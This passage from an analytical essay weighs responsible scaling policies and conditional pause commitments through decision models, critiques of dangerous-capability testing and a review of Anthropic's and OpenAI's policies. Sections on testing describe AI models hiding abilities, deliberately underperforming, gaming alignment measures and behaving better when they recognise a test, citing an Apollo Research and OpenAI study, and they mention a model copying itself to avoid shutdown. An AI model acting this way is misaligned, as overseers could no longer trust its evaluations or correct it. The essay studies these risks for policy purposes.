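Someone certain that protections will be ready has q = 0. They would incur F without gaining anything from avoiding a lag, but they might still make the promise to reassure a government or to encourage rivals to do the same.

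### Why beliefs about protections still matter

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, found a similar pattern in a more elaborate model. He asked when to launch superintelligence if the aim is to give people now alive the longest and best lives. Safety work gradually reduces the risk of a catastrophic launch, but people keep dying of ordinary causes in the meantime. The best wait is longest when safety progress is fairly slow but still useful. If progress is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves little and it is usually better to launch sooner.

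There is an exception in Bostrom's model: if the initial risk is extremely high and safety hardly improves, the best choice is never to launch. Someone in this position, like the pessimist with L at 1,000, can accept a very long delay because the alternative is so bad.

These results depend on whose interests count. Bostrom considered only existing people, and 170,000 of them die each day, which is a strong reason not to wait. Someone who also counts future generations would usually give more weight to avoiding extinction and would accept a longer delay. People who make the same forecast about protections can therefore disagree about k as well as L.

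People may also learn during a pause that the problem is harder than they thought. A commenter on *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* argued that much of the variation in how AI might turn out comes from the difficulty of the underlying problem. Suppose a company enters a pause thinking it equally likely that protections take 2 years or 20 years on average, so it expects to wait 11 years. If five years pass without success, the harder case becomes about 90 percent likely, and the company should expect to wait another 18 years.

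A promise to pause until protections are ready leaves the length of the pause open, and that length can depend on how productive safety research is. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a regulator that limits the monthly risk of catastrophe and makes a developer slow down whenever it would exceed the limit. At his central assumption about research productivity, the limit delays development by 12 months. If research is half as productive, the delay is 25 months, and at a quarter it is 52.

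Gan contrasts a limit on risk with rules that fix how a developer uses its computing power. Those rules set the delay in advance, so the risk varies with how well safety research goes. A conditional pause is more like the limit on risk, because the company sets a standard of protection and lets the delay vary. If protections take four years on average, the illustrative model gives about a 12 percent chance that they arrive within six months, the minimum pause in the Future of Life Institute's letter.

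A regulator needs to know more to promise both a safety standard and a maximum delay than to promise the standard alone. In Gan's main scenario, the regulator can guarantee both only if it can rule out safety research being less than 57 percent as productive as his central assumption. RSPs leave the delay open, so they don't need this kind of guarantee, but the company has to be willing to pause for much longer than it expects.

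### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists have an argument for caution that doesn't depend on pessimism. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that the chance to learn more can be a reason to put off an irreversible decision. Suppose a government is considering a dam that would permanently flood a valley. The dam looks slightly worthwhile on average, but the government may soon learn that the valley is very valuable, and it can still build the dam later if it waits.

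This gain from waiting is called quasi-option value. *Exploring cost-benefit analysis of research, development and innovation infrastructures* (2016) quotes one definition of it as the difference in net benefit between the best decision and one that ignores what people could learn during a delay. Arrow and Fisher accepted that the idea could apply outside environmental economics, since uncertainty, information and irreversibility affect many decisions.

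Training a dangerous model can be irreversible in this sense, because the developer can delete its own copy but can't recall stolen ones. An RSP is a somewhat unusual application of the argument, though, because the company keeps building while it learns. The policy is meant to preserve the company's chance to stop before going too far.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models something closer to this. A firm decides how far to scale up a technology and can't scale it back down. It learns about the dangers by scaling up and by letting time pass. Because the firm may care too little about harm to other people, a regulator caps how far it can scale up in each period and changes the cap as evidence comes in. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this "adaptive speed limit" gives the best worst-case result when the regulator does not know exactly what the firm will learn or how its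 preferences differ from society's.

The model can also include protections, by letting the technology change from dangerous to safe over time. This may happen more slowly at larger scales, where the harms are harder to mitigate. Restraint then gives people time to learn about the danger and to deal with it. In the version of the model with a finite number of technology levels, the adaptive limit is also the only policy with the strongest worst-case guarantee that the regulator would still have reason to keep later. This result applies to a regulator acting for society, whereas a company that limits itself may have stronger reasons to continue by the time a pause is due.

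The economics of irreversible choices doesn't always favour waiting. In climate policy, waiting usually means putting off cuts in emissions. This can be the better choice when scientists are learning quickly and the climate is changing slowly, according to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026). The case for acting early is stronger if learning is slow and tipping points may come quickly.

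A conditional pause resembles the wait-and-see approach to climate policy, because the company continues until it has evidence of danger. This works better if researchers' understanding of the models improves faster than the models become dangerous. If dangerous capabilities may appear suddenly, the same reasoning supports holding back earlier. Pausing may also be partly irreversible, since a company that loses its lead to a rival might never regain it.

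A promise to decide later is only sometimes a real option. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which is about companies adopting AI, draws on earlier management research to set out three requirements for such an option: a credible right to act later, a limited downside, and a meaningful decision about whether to use that right. A developer can normally stop its own training runs. But the downside is limited only if the developer detects the danger before serious harm occurs, and the decision is meaningful only if the developer is willing to stop.

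### What happens during a pause

The illustrative model assumes that s stays the same however late the pause begins. Gan's more detailed model drops this assumption because a company that pauses still has its existing AI model, which may be dangerous. He separates the risk of having an AI model from the risk of moving to a more capable one. A pause temporarily removes the second risk but not the first.

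He gives the value of a short pause as mA − w per month, where m is the protection that a month of safety research adds, A is the total future risk that this protection could reduce, and w is the monthly risk from the model the developer already has. The pause reduces risk if mA is greater than w. If safety researchers learn nothing, m is zero and, in this basic version, pausing only gives the existing model more time to cause harm.

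Gan bases the estimates on a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, AI goes from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. About three quarters of the accumulated risk comes in the last three months. With safety research at its usual level, a short pause reduces overall risk if it starts before month 15.9 and increases it if it starts later. Moving the computing power freed by the pause into safety research moves this cutoff only to month 16.7. These figures rest on judgements rather than measurements of real models.

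The result matters for conditional pauses because they begin only after a warning. If the capability threshold is too high, the company may stop only when its existing model is already very dangerous and little future risk is left to reduce. A lower threshold avoids some of this danger but causes more needless pauses. Alaga and Schuett described the same difficulty in *Coordinated pausing* (September 2023) and left open where the threshold should be.

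Waiting can also have advantages, because more capable models may help with safety research and what researchers learn from early models may not apply to later ones. Gan tests a version in which safety research becomes three times as productive over the 18 months, while half of the earliest knowledge loses its value. In that version, the best time to start a year-long pause is month 9.2, which leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 30 percent for a pause at the beginning. This small difference supports the idea that a later pause can be more useful.

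Gan finds that a year-long pause at the beginning lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety researchers learn nothing during it. The developer resumes with more computing power, so it passes through the later, more dangerous stages faster. The same pause increases risk if it begins at month 12.8 or later. The benefit also depends on the assumption that moving faster doesn't make each step disproportionately more dangerous. If it does, catching up quickly could be harmful.

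Rivals affect s, the share of the loss that a pause prevents. If one company stops and another soon builds an equally dangerous model without protections, the pause may prevent very little. With s at 0.1, none of the three people in the illustration gains from committing when L is 100. The pessimist with L at 1,000 only breaks even, because a twenty-year pause causes a loss of 100 and prevents a loss of the same size.

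*Coordinated pausing* proposes a way to raise s. If one developer's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, other developers would learn of it and pause work on similar models. They would resume only after someone had analysed the danger and adequate precautions were in place. This would burden more companies than a pause by one developer, but it would be much more likely to prevent the harm.

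Without coordination, a developer with a six-month lead can pause for about 12 months before its follower overtakes it, according to the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). This figure hardly changes if full-speed development lasts 36 months instead of 18, but it mainly reflects the 12-month catch-up time to which the model is fitted. Such a pause is still far shorter than the twenty-year one that the pessimist expects.

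### Pausing immediately

The same illustration can compare a conditional pause with one that starts now and lasts until protections are ready. An immediate pause has a downside of k × p but prevents any lag, so its value is q × s × L − k × p. The comparison assumes that protections arrive equally fast either way, that either pause prevents the whole loss when it works, and that F is small enough to ignore.

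| | Optimist | Undecided | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate pause, L = 100 | 15 | 30 | −9 |
| Conditional pause with perfect tests, L = 100 | 22.5 | 40 | 0 |
| Detection rate below which an immediate pause is better | 67% | 75% | None |
| Immediate pause, L = 1,000 | 240 | 480 | 809 |
| Conditional pause with perfect tests, L = 1,000 | 247.5 | 490 | 818 |
| Detection rate below which an immediate pause is better | 97% | 98% | 99% |

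With perfect tests, the conditional pause is better in every case, because the company stops only when it has to. But when L is 1,000, even a small chance that the tests miss the danger can make the immediate pause better. The pessimist should pause immediately unless the tests are at least 99 percent reliable, and the optimist should do so unless they are at least 97 percent reliable. The size of the possible loss therefore matters more here than the forecast about protections.

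In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano estimated a probability of "well over 90%" that Anthropic's proposed threshold for ASL-3 would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe. If d is 95 percent, the conditional pause is better for all three people when L is 100, but the immediate pause is better for all of them when L is 1,000. So people who agree about how good the tests are can still disagree about whether to pause now.

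Karnofsky worries that other people could improve stolen weights, which gives the pessimist another reason to stop early. If thefts before a conditional pause reduce its s from 1 to 0.9, the pause's value to the pessimist with L at 1,000 falls to 727, even with perfect detection. An immediate pause would be worth 809 if nobody had already stolen a model that could become dangerous.

There are also reasons to wait for evidence before pausing. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and be less willing to stop when a pause would help. He also shares Karnofsky's concern about very fast progress once a pause ends. Safety researchers may make slower progress without more capable models to study, in which case protections would take longer to develop under an immediate pause than the comparison assumes.

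In one version of Bostrom's model, the decision-maker uses safety tests to decide when to launch. The decision-maker does not know at first whether the risk of catastrophe is 1 percent, 99 percent or one of several values in between. Each time safety work reduces the risk by another fifth, researchers test the system, which fails with a probability equal to its remaining risk. The best policy is to launch fairly soon if the tests go well and keep waiting if they go badly.

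These tests are crude and usually can't distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk, but they still lead to better decisions on average than having no tests. However, this model assumes that testing is safe because a catastrophe can happen only when someone launches the system. If the system could escape or be stolen during testing, the case for relying on tests would be weaker.

An immediate pause also needs people who can bring it about. The table assumes that the pause prevents the whole loss, but one company can't ensure that by stopping alone.

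### Would people who disagree with Karnofsky support it?

Karnofsky thought RSPs should also appeal to the three groups he wanted to compromise with. The first group found the risks far off or ridiculous. The second expected safety work to keep up with capabilities, partly because more advanced models would help researchers. The third thought the risks might be small and cared more about American leadership.

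His argument works best for people who expect safety work to keep up. Unless they are certain, they assign some small probability, q, to its falling behind, so they can gain from a commitment with little downside. They can also let companies keep building the models that, in their view, safety research needs. If pausing slowed that research, the pause might last longer, but committing can still be worthwhile. Doubling the optimist's expected pause from two years to four reduces the value of committing from 22.5 to 20.

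People who think the danger is far off may also have a reason to commit. If they expect the capability to take 100 years on average and protections to take 4, the capability still has nearly a 4 percent chance of coming first, and the commitment is worth about 3. That is enough if the burden of testing is very small, although the benefit would be worth less to someone who discounts the distant future. People who think the danger is ridiculous put L close to zero and have almost nothing to gain. They may tolerate a promise they never expect to use, but false alarms would give them a good reason to oppose it.

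The argument is weakest for people who care most about staying ahead. They think that L is small, that each year of pausing gives up a lot, and that rivals would undo much of the benefit. If L is 20 and k is 10, any pause longer than two years loses more than it could save. These people might support an RSP that includes the exception for less cautious competitors, but the exception weakens the promise for people who support RSPs because they want companies to stop.

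*Coordinated pausing* cites a survey of 51 experts that gives some evidence of broad agreement in 2023. In the survey, 98 percent agreed that AI companies should test for dangerous capabilities, and 93 percent agreed that companies should pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous ones. The word "sufficiently" makes the second statement easier to accept, since people with very different thresholds can agree with it.

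Karnofsky recognised that people could agree on some conditions for a pause and still disagree about others. He thought the most valuable step was to agree that companies should prepare for a pause at all, and that people could revise the conditions later. But a group that supported the commitment because it never expected to pause would have a reason to loosen the conditions once a pause seemed likely.

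## Does the design instead assume optimism about testing?

Under an RSP, a company stops only after someone notices a danger. In the calculations above, a few missed warnings were enough to make an immediate pause the better choice. Several critics in 2023 thought the advocates were relying on unstated optimism about testing. In the critics' view, Karnofsky and Christiano might be pessimistic about protections, but their design would fail before protections came into play, when a tester examined a dangerous model and found nothing wrong.

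*Responsible scaling policy TLDR*, a short forum post whose author did not speak for ARC Evals, lists three things a developer would need to be able to do: think of all the major kinds of AI risk, find simple tasks that models master well before each danger arrives, and get any AI system to try its best at those tasks. A developer that can do all three, and actually runs the tests, gets plenty of warning, but critics doubted each of these abilities.

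### Risks that nobody notices

A comment on the ARC Evals post, *Making safety commitments conditional on risks is nice*, objected that companies can make commitments conditional only on "risks that we notice". The commenter thought this clearly inadequate and was disappointed that ARC Evals had not drawn this distinction "in giant red letters". The commenter argued that without fundamental breakthroughs in understanding, tests can show that a model is dangerous but never that it is safe.

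Completing a dangerous task shows that a model can do it, but failing is less conclusive. The model may lack the ability, the testers may have prompted it badly, or the danger may lie in some other task that nobody thought to try. Anthropic accepted most of this in its first policy. It wrote that nobody could yet put a true upper bound on what a generative model can do, and that it did not expect its tests to be comprehensive. It had concentrated on the sources of catastrophe that it thought likely to come first and for which it could design reasonable tests.

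A critic in the same thread described how even careful testers could miss a danger. A model might follow a rule that makes it behave well when it has few resources, then do something quite different once it has many. If it never has many resources during training or testing, nobody sees the second behaviour. The critic did not think this especially probable, but used it to show that testers can be wrong even when the model isn't deceiving them.

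The commenter on the other side was about 95 percent confident that deliberate deception would not spoil capability tests of the models of the time, which learned mainly by predicting text. But the commenter acknowledged several sources of ordinary error. A developer is probably much worse than the public as a whole at drawing out a model's abilities, and less inventive about ways to do harm. People can also combine several AI systems to get around the restrictions on each.

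simeon_c (2023), in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, turned the complaint into a comparison with other dangerous industries. The author, Simeon Campos, took an international risk-management standard, ISO 31000, as his benchmark, while admitting that experts considered it weak. Under ordinary risk management, an organisation first decides how much risk it will accept, in terms of likelihood and severity. It then searches systematically for everything that could go wrong, estimates each risk, and makes changes until what remains is acceptable. Tests of a model's behaviour belong near the end of this process, where they check that known risks are staying within bounds. Campos thought RSPs used the tests as a substitute for the earlier steps.

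His best example is a sample threshold for biological weapons from ARC Evals. A model would cross it if it made most people with a life-science degree about as effective at developing a weapon as specialists with doctorates are without AI. Campos asked why it should be most of them, and whether 10 percent would be fine. Nobody can answer without saying what outcome the threshold is meant to prevent and how high a chance of it is acceptable, such as a 0.1 percent chance of killing more than 1 percent of humanity. American nuclear regulators do set such a limit, requiring that a reactor design have a theoretical chance of core damage no higher than one in 10,000 per year.

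A number of this kind would make a policy easier to criticise, but it would not improve the tests. Campos acknowledged that engineers can estimate a reactor's risk because they understand how it works and how it fails, and that nobody understands large language models that well. An estimate for AI would rest on forecasters' judgement. When he informally asked some forecasters and safety researchers he knew, they put the annual chance that an ASL-3 system causes human extinction at several percent, and as high as 5 percent given how poorly people could then measure capabilities. He wanted an independent body to choose a representative panel that would make the estimate properly and publish its method.

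Hubinger's reply to Campos addressed politics, not testing. Christiano dealt with unknown dangers more directly in the discussion of his own post. He called them a totally valid basis for concern, but didn't think critics could shift the burden of proof just by saying it had shifted. They would have to persuade governments or developers that an unforeseen danger could cause a catastrophe before a company stopped. He thought RSPs helped with this, because a company that says exactly what it will do is easier to criticise than one that promises to be safe. His critic agreed that concrete policies were much better than nothing, but compared fixing only the known problems to training on the test set, which gives an excellent score but shows little about how the system will do on anything new.

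### Setting the alarm early

The advocates' main answer was that the tests only have to give a warning before a model becomes dangerous, not find the exact point at which it does. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, another forum post, gives three reasons for a safety buffer below the real threshold: testers may fail to bring out all of a model's ability, the company may need months of warning, and people may later find better ways to use the same model.

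Anthropic measured its buffer in effective compute, a measure of training effort that counts better training methods as extra computing power. It committed to testing its models after every fourfold increase and aimed for a sixfold buffer. If a model falls just short of the warning threshold, it may have up to four times the effective compute by the next test, which leaves a factor of 1.5 before the level Anthropic was worried about. Improvements in tools and fine-tuning could use up some of that margin between training runs, so the company also promised tests every three months.

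The buffer's reliability depends on how much effort testers put into each test. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests may fail a test of biological knowledge even though it knows enough to pass easily. Anthropic warned its testers about this and promised to use methods close to the best it had. It also defined ASL-3 to include anything a model could do after further work costing less than 1 percent of its training budget, since someone who stole the model could afford that work too.

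For autonomous replication, Anthropic would treat a 50 percent overall success rate on a list of tasks as the trigger. The commenter, probably Beth Barnes, thought the details of the method mattered a lot. Testers would count a task as passed if the model succeeded in as few as 10 percent of attempts. They would fine-tune the model on similar tasks beforehand and spend about $1,000 of computing power running it on each task. So a model that succeeded one time in ten on half the tasks would already reach the trigger, long before it could operate independently on the internet.

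In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano gave his figure of "well over 90%" for this threshold as a judgement, without a calculation. In the same post he called the tests behind the threshold extremely rough and preliminary, and wanted better ones with a clearer relationship to risk. His confidence is compatible with this criticism, because a crude test can still give reliable warning if it is sensitive enough. He also saw a small but non-negligible risk below the threshold, and would have voted for a lower one.

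His confidence applied only to ASL-3. Anthropic expected ASL-4 tests to be harder to design, partly because a misaligned model at that level might be aware enough to hide its abilities, and partly because it could be hard to predict what a large group of models could do together.

Early alarms also leave a period before they go off when it is unclear whether a company should proceed. One commenter imagined Anthropic's researchers putting a 10 percent chance on the next fourfold increase producing an ASL-3 model while the company had only ASL-2 protections. The commenter thought it safer to have ASL-3 protections in place before crossing the ASL-3 threshold, with or without a buffer. Another commenter argued that developers can make the chance of noticing a danger about as high as they like by using more sensitive tests, which would make detection an engineering problem rather than a flaw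 in the whole idea. That is probably right for dangers that people have already identified and can turn into tasks, but more sensitivity doesn't help with a danger nobody has written a test for.

Writing the tasks is also hard. According to METR (2024), researchers trying to measure dangerous autonomy don't know exactly how autonomous agents would cause harm, how the world would respond to an attack, or which abilities an attack would need. Law, ethics and computing budgets also limit how realistic a test can be. METR wanted a continuous measure so that researchers could forecast progress, express a safety buffer in the same units, and see how close companies were to needing particular protections.

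### Who has to prove what?

Some critics thought RSPs put the burden of proof in the wrong place, because a company could keep scaling until somebody proved its model was dangerous. They wanted companies to show that scaling was safe before doing it.

A commenter on Karnofsky's post replied that capability tests already require the company to argue that its models are safe. Anthropic in effect argued that its 2023 models were too weak to cause a catastrophe because they had fallen short of ASL-3 abilities in testing. The commenter put the overall risk below 1 percent for as long as Anthropic could make this exact argument. They attributed most of that risk to the chance that abilities would jump between two tests, and less to models that deliberately underperform or to dangerous acts that are easier than the test tasks.

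The commenter was talking about models that test below ASL-3, while Campos's poll was about models that have reached it. Someone could therefore consistently believe both estimates, even though the commenter's sounds far more optimistic.

The same commenter said that the argument "will obviously fail at some point". It works only while models are weak. Once a model is capable enough to pass the tests, the company needs a different argument, such as showing that its protections will hold or that the model has no dangerous aims. Hubinger's scenario in *RSPs are pauses done right* also moves from testing what a model can do to testing how well its developer understands it.

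Capability tests can put the burden of proof on the developer, but the proof they allow is valid only for a limited time. An RSP takes this into account if the company stops once the proof is no longer valid. Continuing to run the same tests and treating the results as reassurance would be a serious failure.

### Training models to pass

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, raised a more cynical possibility under the ARC Evals post. He thought the plan implied that developers would define some measures of misalignment, get their models to meet them, and conclude that the models were aligned. He expected developers to optimise for the measures, or end up with models that only appeared aligned, and then scale up those models until the models could take over. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once they start aiming at it.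 Habryka wanted a clear threshold that nobody could game and that would almost completely halt AI development, and he couldn't see how the proposal helped with that.

One reply expressed optimism that researchers could find thresholds, below the dangerous level, that nobody could game too much. Whether this is plausible depends on what the test measures.

Tests that properly measure a model's abilities are relatively hard to game. Under Anthropic's 2023 definition, training a model to decline dangerous requests did not change whether it counted as ASL-3, because the definition covered the model's underlying knowledge at any stage of training, including before it learned to refuse. To avoid the classification, a developer would have to remove the dangerous knowledge itself, and a model without that knowledge would be less dangerous.

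Developers can also get the result they want without changing the model, by choosing easy tasks or putting little effort into drawing out its abilities. Another critic suspected that companies had more incentive to tick the "passed this eval" box than to make their systems safe. ARC Evals' requirements on outside scrutiny are supposed to address this, but Christiano noted that even for Anthropic's security, nobody had yet worked out suitable audits.

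Habryka's objection is much stronger for tests of alignment, because the developer wants a good score and can train on whatever behaviour produces one. Hubinger agreed with much of this. He wanted RSPs to leave a gap for understanding-based evaluations because he thought any measure people could write down in 2023 would be easy to game. A critic replied that this made it look as if companies were waiting to see which standards they could meet and then adopting those. The critic wanted very conservative requirements from the start, which companies could relax only after outsiders had reviewed a compelling argument for doing so.

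### The dispute over a tenfold cut

Christiano's estimate that very good RSPs could cut risk perhaps tenfold looks like the clearest case of optimism about testing. But the commenter who called it wild mostly doubted that the resulting pause would help enough. Even if the tests worked almost perfectly, the commenter expected them to lead to a pause of a few years at most. The commenter thought this was unlikely to change the outcome, because whether AI goes well depends largely on how hard alignment is.

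To calculate how much this matters, suppose that tests catch some share of the dangers in time, people successfully deal with some share of those, and the rest turn out as badly as they would have without a policy.

| Share of noticed dangers that people deal with | Tests catch 50% | Tests catch 95% | Tests catch all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.1 times less risk | 1.2 times | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 1.3 times | 1.9 times | 2 times |
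| 95% | 1.9 times | 10 times | 20 times |

To cut risk tenfold, both shares have to be around 95 percent. If people can deal with only a fifth of the dangers they notice, even perfect tests remove only a fifth of the risk, which is the 1.25-fold reduction in the top right-hand cell. After some discussion, the commenter came close to this figure, raising their estimate from a reduction of about 1.15 times to about 1.25 times because they accepted that strong international regulation can have large effects.

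Christiano said that the tenfold figure reflected the chance of getting clear evidence before a catastrophe, assuming that governments and companies then acted on it very well. He thought tests had to apply a consistent standard that identified more than 90 percent of unsafe systems, but did not have to classify every system correctly. The commenter thought 90 percent was too low, and pointed out that a stricter standard means a longer pause. During a long pause, countries might refuse to take part or pull out, and people might keep improving models that were already public.

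Christiano also expected a halt to change how people tested systems. By then developers would have years of experience with the dangerous systems, and if one claimed that it alone had solved safety, everyone else would examine the claim very closely. The commenter agreed with the direction of this argument but was much less confident that anyone could reliably tell whether a system near or above human level was safe, even after years of work.

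The biggest remaining disagreement was over how much effort can achieve. Christiano estimated that a world that had halted AI development would put in about a thousand times as much effort as a low-effort world, and he strongly disagreed that this might barely reduce the risk. The commenter first guessed that the extra effort would remove about 5 percent of the risk, and later thought about 20 percent seemed reasonable. They also forecast that a strong international treaty, if it came into force, would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe from about 60 to 50 percent. In March 2026 they marked that forecast as one they no longer agreed with, but didn't give a new number.

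Christiano narrowed the claim further in another exchange. He had elsewhere put a 15 percent probability on humanity going badly wrong in some other way during a period of very fast technological change, for example by creating a permanent dystopia. When asked whether a very good RSP would also cut that risk tenfold, he said that it wouldn't, and that very few AI policies would.

The tenfold estimate therefore depends on optimism about testing and a lot of optimism about governments. It also describes an ideal policy, and nobody in the dispute claimed a tenfold cut for Anthropic's policy alone. In a passage quoted in *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, Habryka complained that people kept conflating Anthropic's policy, the only real example at the time, with the ideal that some people at ARC Evals had in mind.

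### Too strict or too weak

According to a later, friendly review of the ARC Evals post on LessWrong, it had since become clear that "nobody knows how to write an RSP" that is predictably neither far too aggressive nor very weak. This is partly because the tests are imprecise. If researchers could measure danger accurately, they could set the threshold just below it. Since they can't, a company has to choose between pausing for some models that would have been harmless and continuing with some that are dangerous.

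One participant in the 2023 thread thought developers could make this trade-off sensibly, but that a well-calibrated standard would almost certainly seem too cautious intuitively. That would make it hard to get companies to adopt effective policies.

Anthropic's policy included a procedure for false alarms. If a model triggered a test and the company lacked the protections for the next level, it would pause and investigate. If it concluded that the test had been too conservative and that the model was far from the next level of risk, it would write new tests, update the policy and resume training. Some provision like this is necessary, because otherwise one badly designed test could stop a company for years. But it also lets a company that wants to continue decide that its own test was wrong. Campos had the same worry about words like "unlikely", because if a company calls an event unlikely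 and it happens, no one can tell whether the company assessed the risk badly or had bad luck.

In another LessWrong post, a writer tried to show how far the thresholds for pausing had already moved by imagining a commitment from 2020 to pause if an AI showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. The writer argued that models had since done this or come close, and thought developers should act as if they had made that promise. It is easy to imagine a company agreeing to such a condition in 2020 and later explaining why the behaviour didn't count.

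By 2026 some supporters of RSPs also acknowledged the fourth difficulty. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the third version of Anthropic's policy, accepts that vague and flexible commitments leave more room for motivated reasoning. But its author had come to think that binding commitments were harder to get right than expected. AI changes quickly, so a company can be bound to do things that no longer help with safety and have to put off more useful work.

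### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The 2023 debate about tests was mostly about what might go wrong. Later results bear on two of the items listed at the start: whether models try their best, and whether the tasks still give useful warning.

In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about a written rule against covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions or deliberately doing badly on a test. They then measured how often the models took covert actions in 26 evaluations that differed from the training and covered more than 180 environments. The rate for o3 fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent.

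Some of this large improvement may have come from the models noticing that they were being tested for alignment. Their written reasoning often showed that they recognised this. When the researchers changed that reasoning, the models took fewer covert actions if they thought they were in a test and more if they thought they weren't.

This is fairly strong evidence for Habryka's objection, because a developer that trains for good scores can get them partly for the wrong reason. It is weaker evidence against capability tests, because a model that behaves better when it recognises a test still shows its abilities unless it is also holding back. But the covert actions in the study did include deliberate underperformance, which would make a capability test falsely reassuring. The commenter who was 95 percent confident in 2023 had limited the claim to the models of the time, whereas the models in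 the study reason at length before they answer.

METR had a simpler difficulty in 2026, which was getting reliable measurements. By then it had the kind of continuous measure it had wanted in 2024. This measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated in May 2026, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In June it did not consider its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol robust either.

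METR's tasks could still show that a model had exceeded their range. They had not missed a dangerous model, and a company that used them as an alarm would have been warned. But METR could no longer say how far beyond the range a model had gone, or how quickly the next one was approaching some higher threshold. That damages the safety buffer, which depends on measuring the distance that remains. Companies also can no longer argue that a model is safe because it fails the tasks, much as the commenter on Karnofsky's post had predicted.

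When tests can no longer rule out a dangerous capability, a cautious policy treats the model as if it had that capability, so worse measurement leads to earlier pauses. If a policy instead requires positive proof of danger, worse measurement leads to fewer pauses. The 2023 advocates wanted the cautious approach, and ARC Evals asked for limits that cover observations showing that scaling "strongly might be" unsafe. How much weak testing matters in practice depends on which approach a company takes when its results are ambiguous.

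### The optimism that remains

The design does need people to notice danger in time. They have to think of the danger, write a task that gives early warning, and get the model to show its real ability. They have to do so before a catastrophe and before the company has gone too far for a pause to help. ARC Evals, now METR, warned that tests could be unreliable, but the warning came near the end of a hopeful document, and the critics were right that the whole proposal depended on those tests.

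A conditional pause commitment can work even if no one solves alignment in time, because a company that has noticed the danger stays paused. Someone who is confident about detecting danger but hopeless about alignment can therefore consistently support a responsible scaling policy (RSP), provided they think a very long pause is possible.

The company has to rely on testing again when it wants to resume, because it must judge whether its protections are good enough. For the most capable models, that includes judging whether they are aligned. A false alarm at the start would delay the company by some months, but wrongly approving the protections at the end would release the danger that prompted the pause, after everyone had agreed that it was real. The Apollo Research and OpenAI results are more worrying for this second judgement than for the first, since a model that behaves well because it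 recognises a test is most likely to mislead people who are looking for evidence of good behaviour.

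## What do company policies say happens when protections are not ready?

Company policies differ mainly in how early they stop work when protections are missing. Anthropic's first policy could stop the company from training a model. OpenAI's framework mostly delays release and requires a halt to development only at its highest level of capability. Both companies also kept some freedom to continue if a competitor went ahead without adequate protections.

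### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic's 2023 policy required a pause "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures" for the relevant level. The company had to have ASL-3 security in place before it trained an ASL-3 model, and the safeguards against misuse in place before anyone, including its own staff, used the model.

If a model triggered a test for the next level and the security for that level was ready, Anthropic would turn on that security and continue. If the security was not ready, Anthropic would pause and investigate, and its next step would depend on what it found.

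| What Anthropic finds | What it must do |
|---|---|
| The test was too cautious and the model is not close to the next level | Write new tests, update the policy and resume training |
| The model is close to the next level | Keep training paused until it has defined that level and put the required security in place |
| The model passed the next level during training | Lock down the weights immediately, consider deleting them, and revise the policy to prevent a repeat |
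| A model already on sale is more capable than the tests showed | Stop supplying new customers and check existing uses for serious risks |

The rule for models already on sale was the mildest. Anthropic expected that it would rarely need to withdraw a model, because of its safety buffer. In an emergency, it would quickly add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving existing customers. The policy therefore accepted that some people might keep using a model for a while before its protections were ready.

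Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, though it did not say how long a pause it should be able to afford. Financial preparation matters because a company that depends on income from its next model will find it hard to pause, even if it has promised to. During a pause, Anthropic's partners would keep their access to models that had already passed safety evaluations.

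In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic described the pause as temporary. It argued that the policy created a direct incentive to solve safety problems, because doing so would allow the company to resume scaling. During a pause, it could use its most powerful existing models to help develop the missing protections. The policy did not guarantee a short pause, but Anthropic could change the conditions for ending one. Its board could approve a revision after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another governing body of the company, and Anthropic would publish the change before acting on it.

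### Protections that nobody had defined

Anthropic's 2023 policy set detailed requirements only up to ASL-3. The company promised to define ASL-4 before training past the point where a model triggered the ASL-3 tests, and ASL-5 before training ASL-4 models. It called this "building the airplane while flying it". Anthropic had based its scheme on biosafety levels, which apply to pathogens that already exist, but nobody had yet built an ASL-4 system. It thought any detailed requirements it wrote in 2023 would almost certainly be out of date by the time it needed them.

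Anthropic offered an early guess at what ASL-4 would involve. A model at that level might be the main source of national security risk in an area like cyberattacks. It might be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown indefinitely unless people made a focused effort to stop it. Or its weights might greatly help a malicious group develop more dangerous AI.

Under this arrangement, Anthropic would have to stop if it reached ASL-3 without having defined ASL-4. It could easily avoid this, because it can write the definition whenever it needs one. By then it will also have a good idea of which protections it can have ready, and it may be tempted to require only those. Writing the requirements early would have reduced this temptation, but Anthropic would have known much less when it wrote them.

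### Could a security checklist ever force a pause?

There was some dispute about whether requiring a list of achievable security steps could ever lead to a pause. A company can limit access to the model weights, or set up a programme to detect insider threats, if it hires enough people and starts early enough. If the policy requires nothing more, a pause would probably result from bad planning rather than an unsolved problem.

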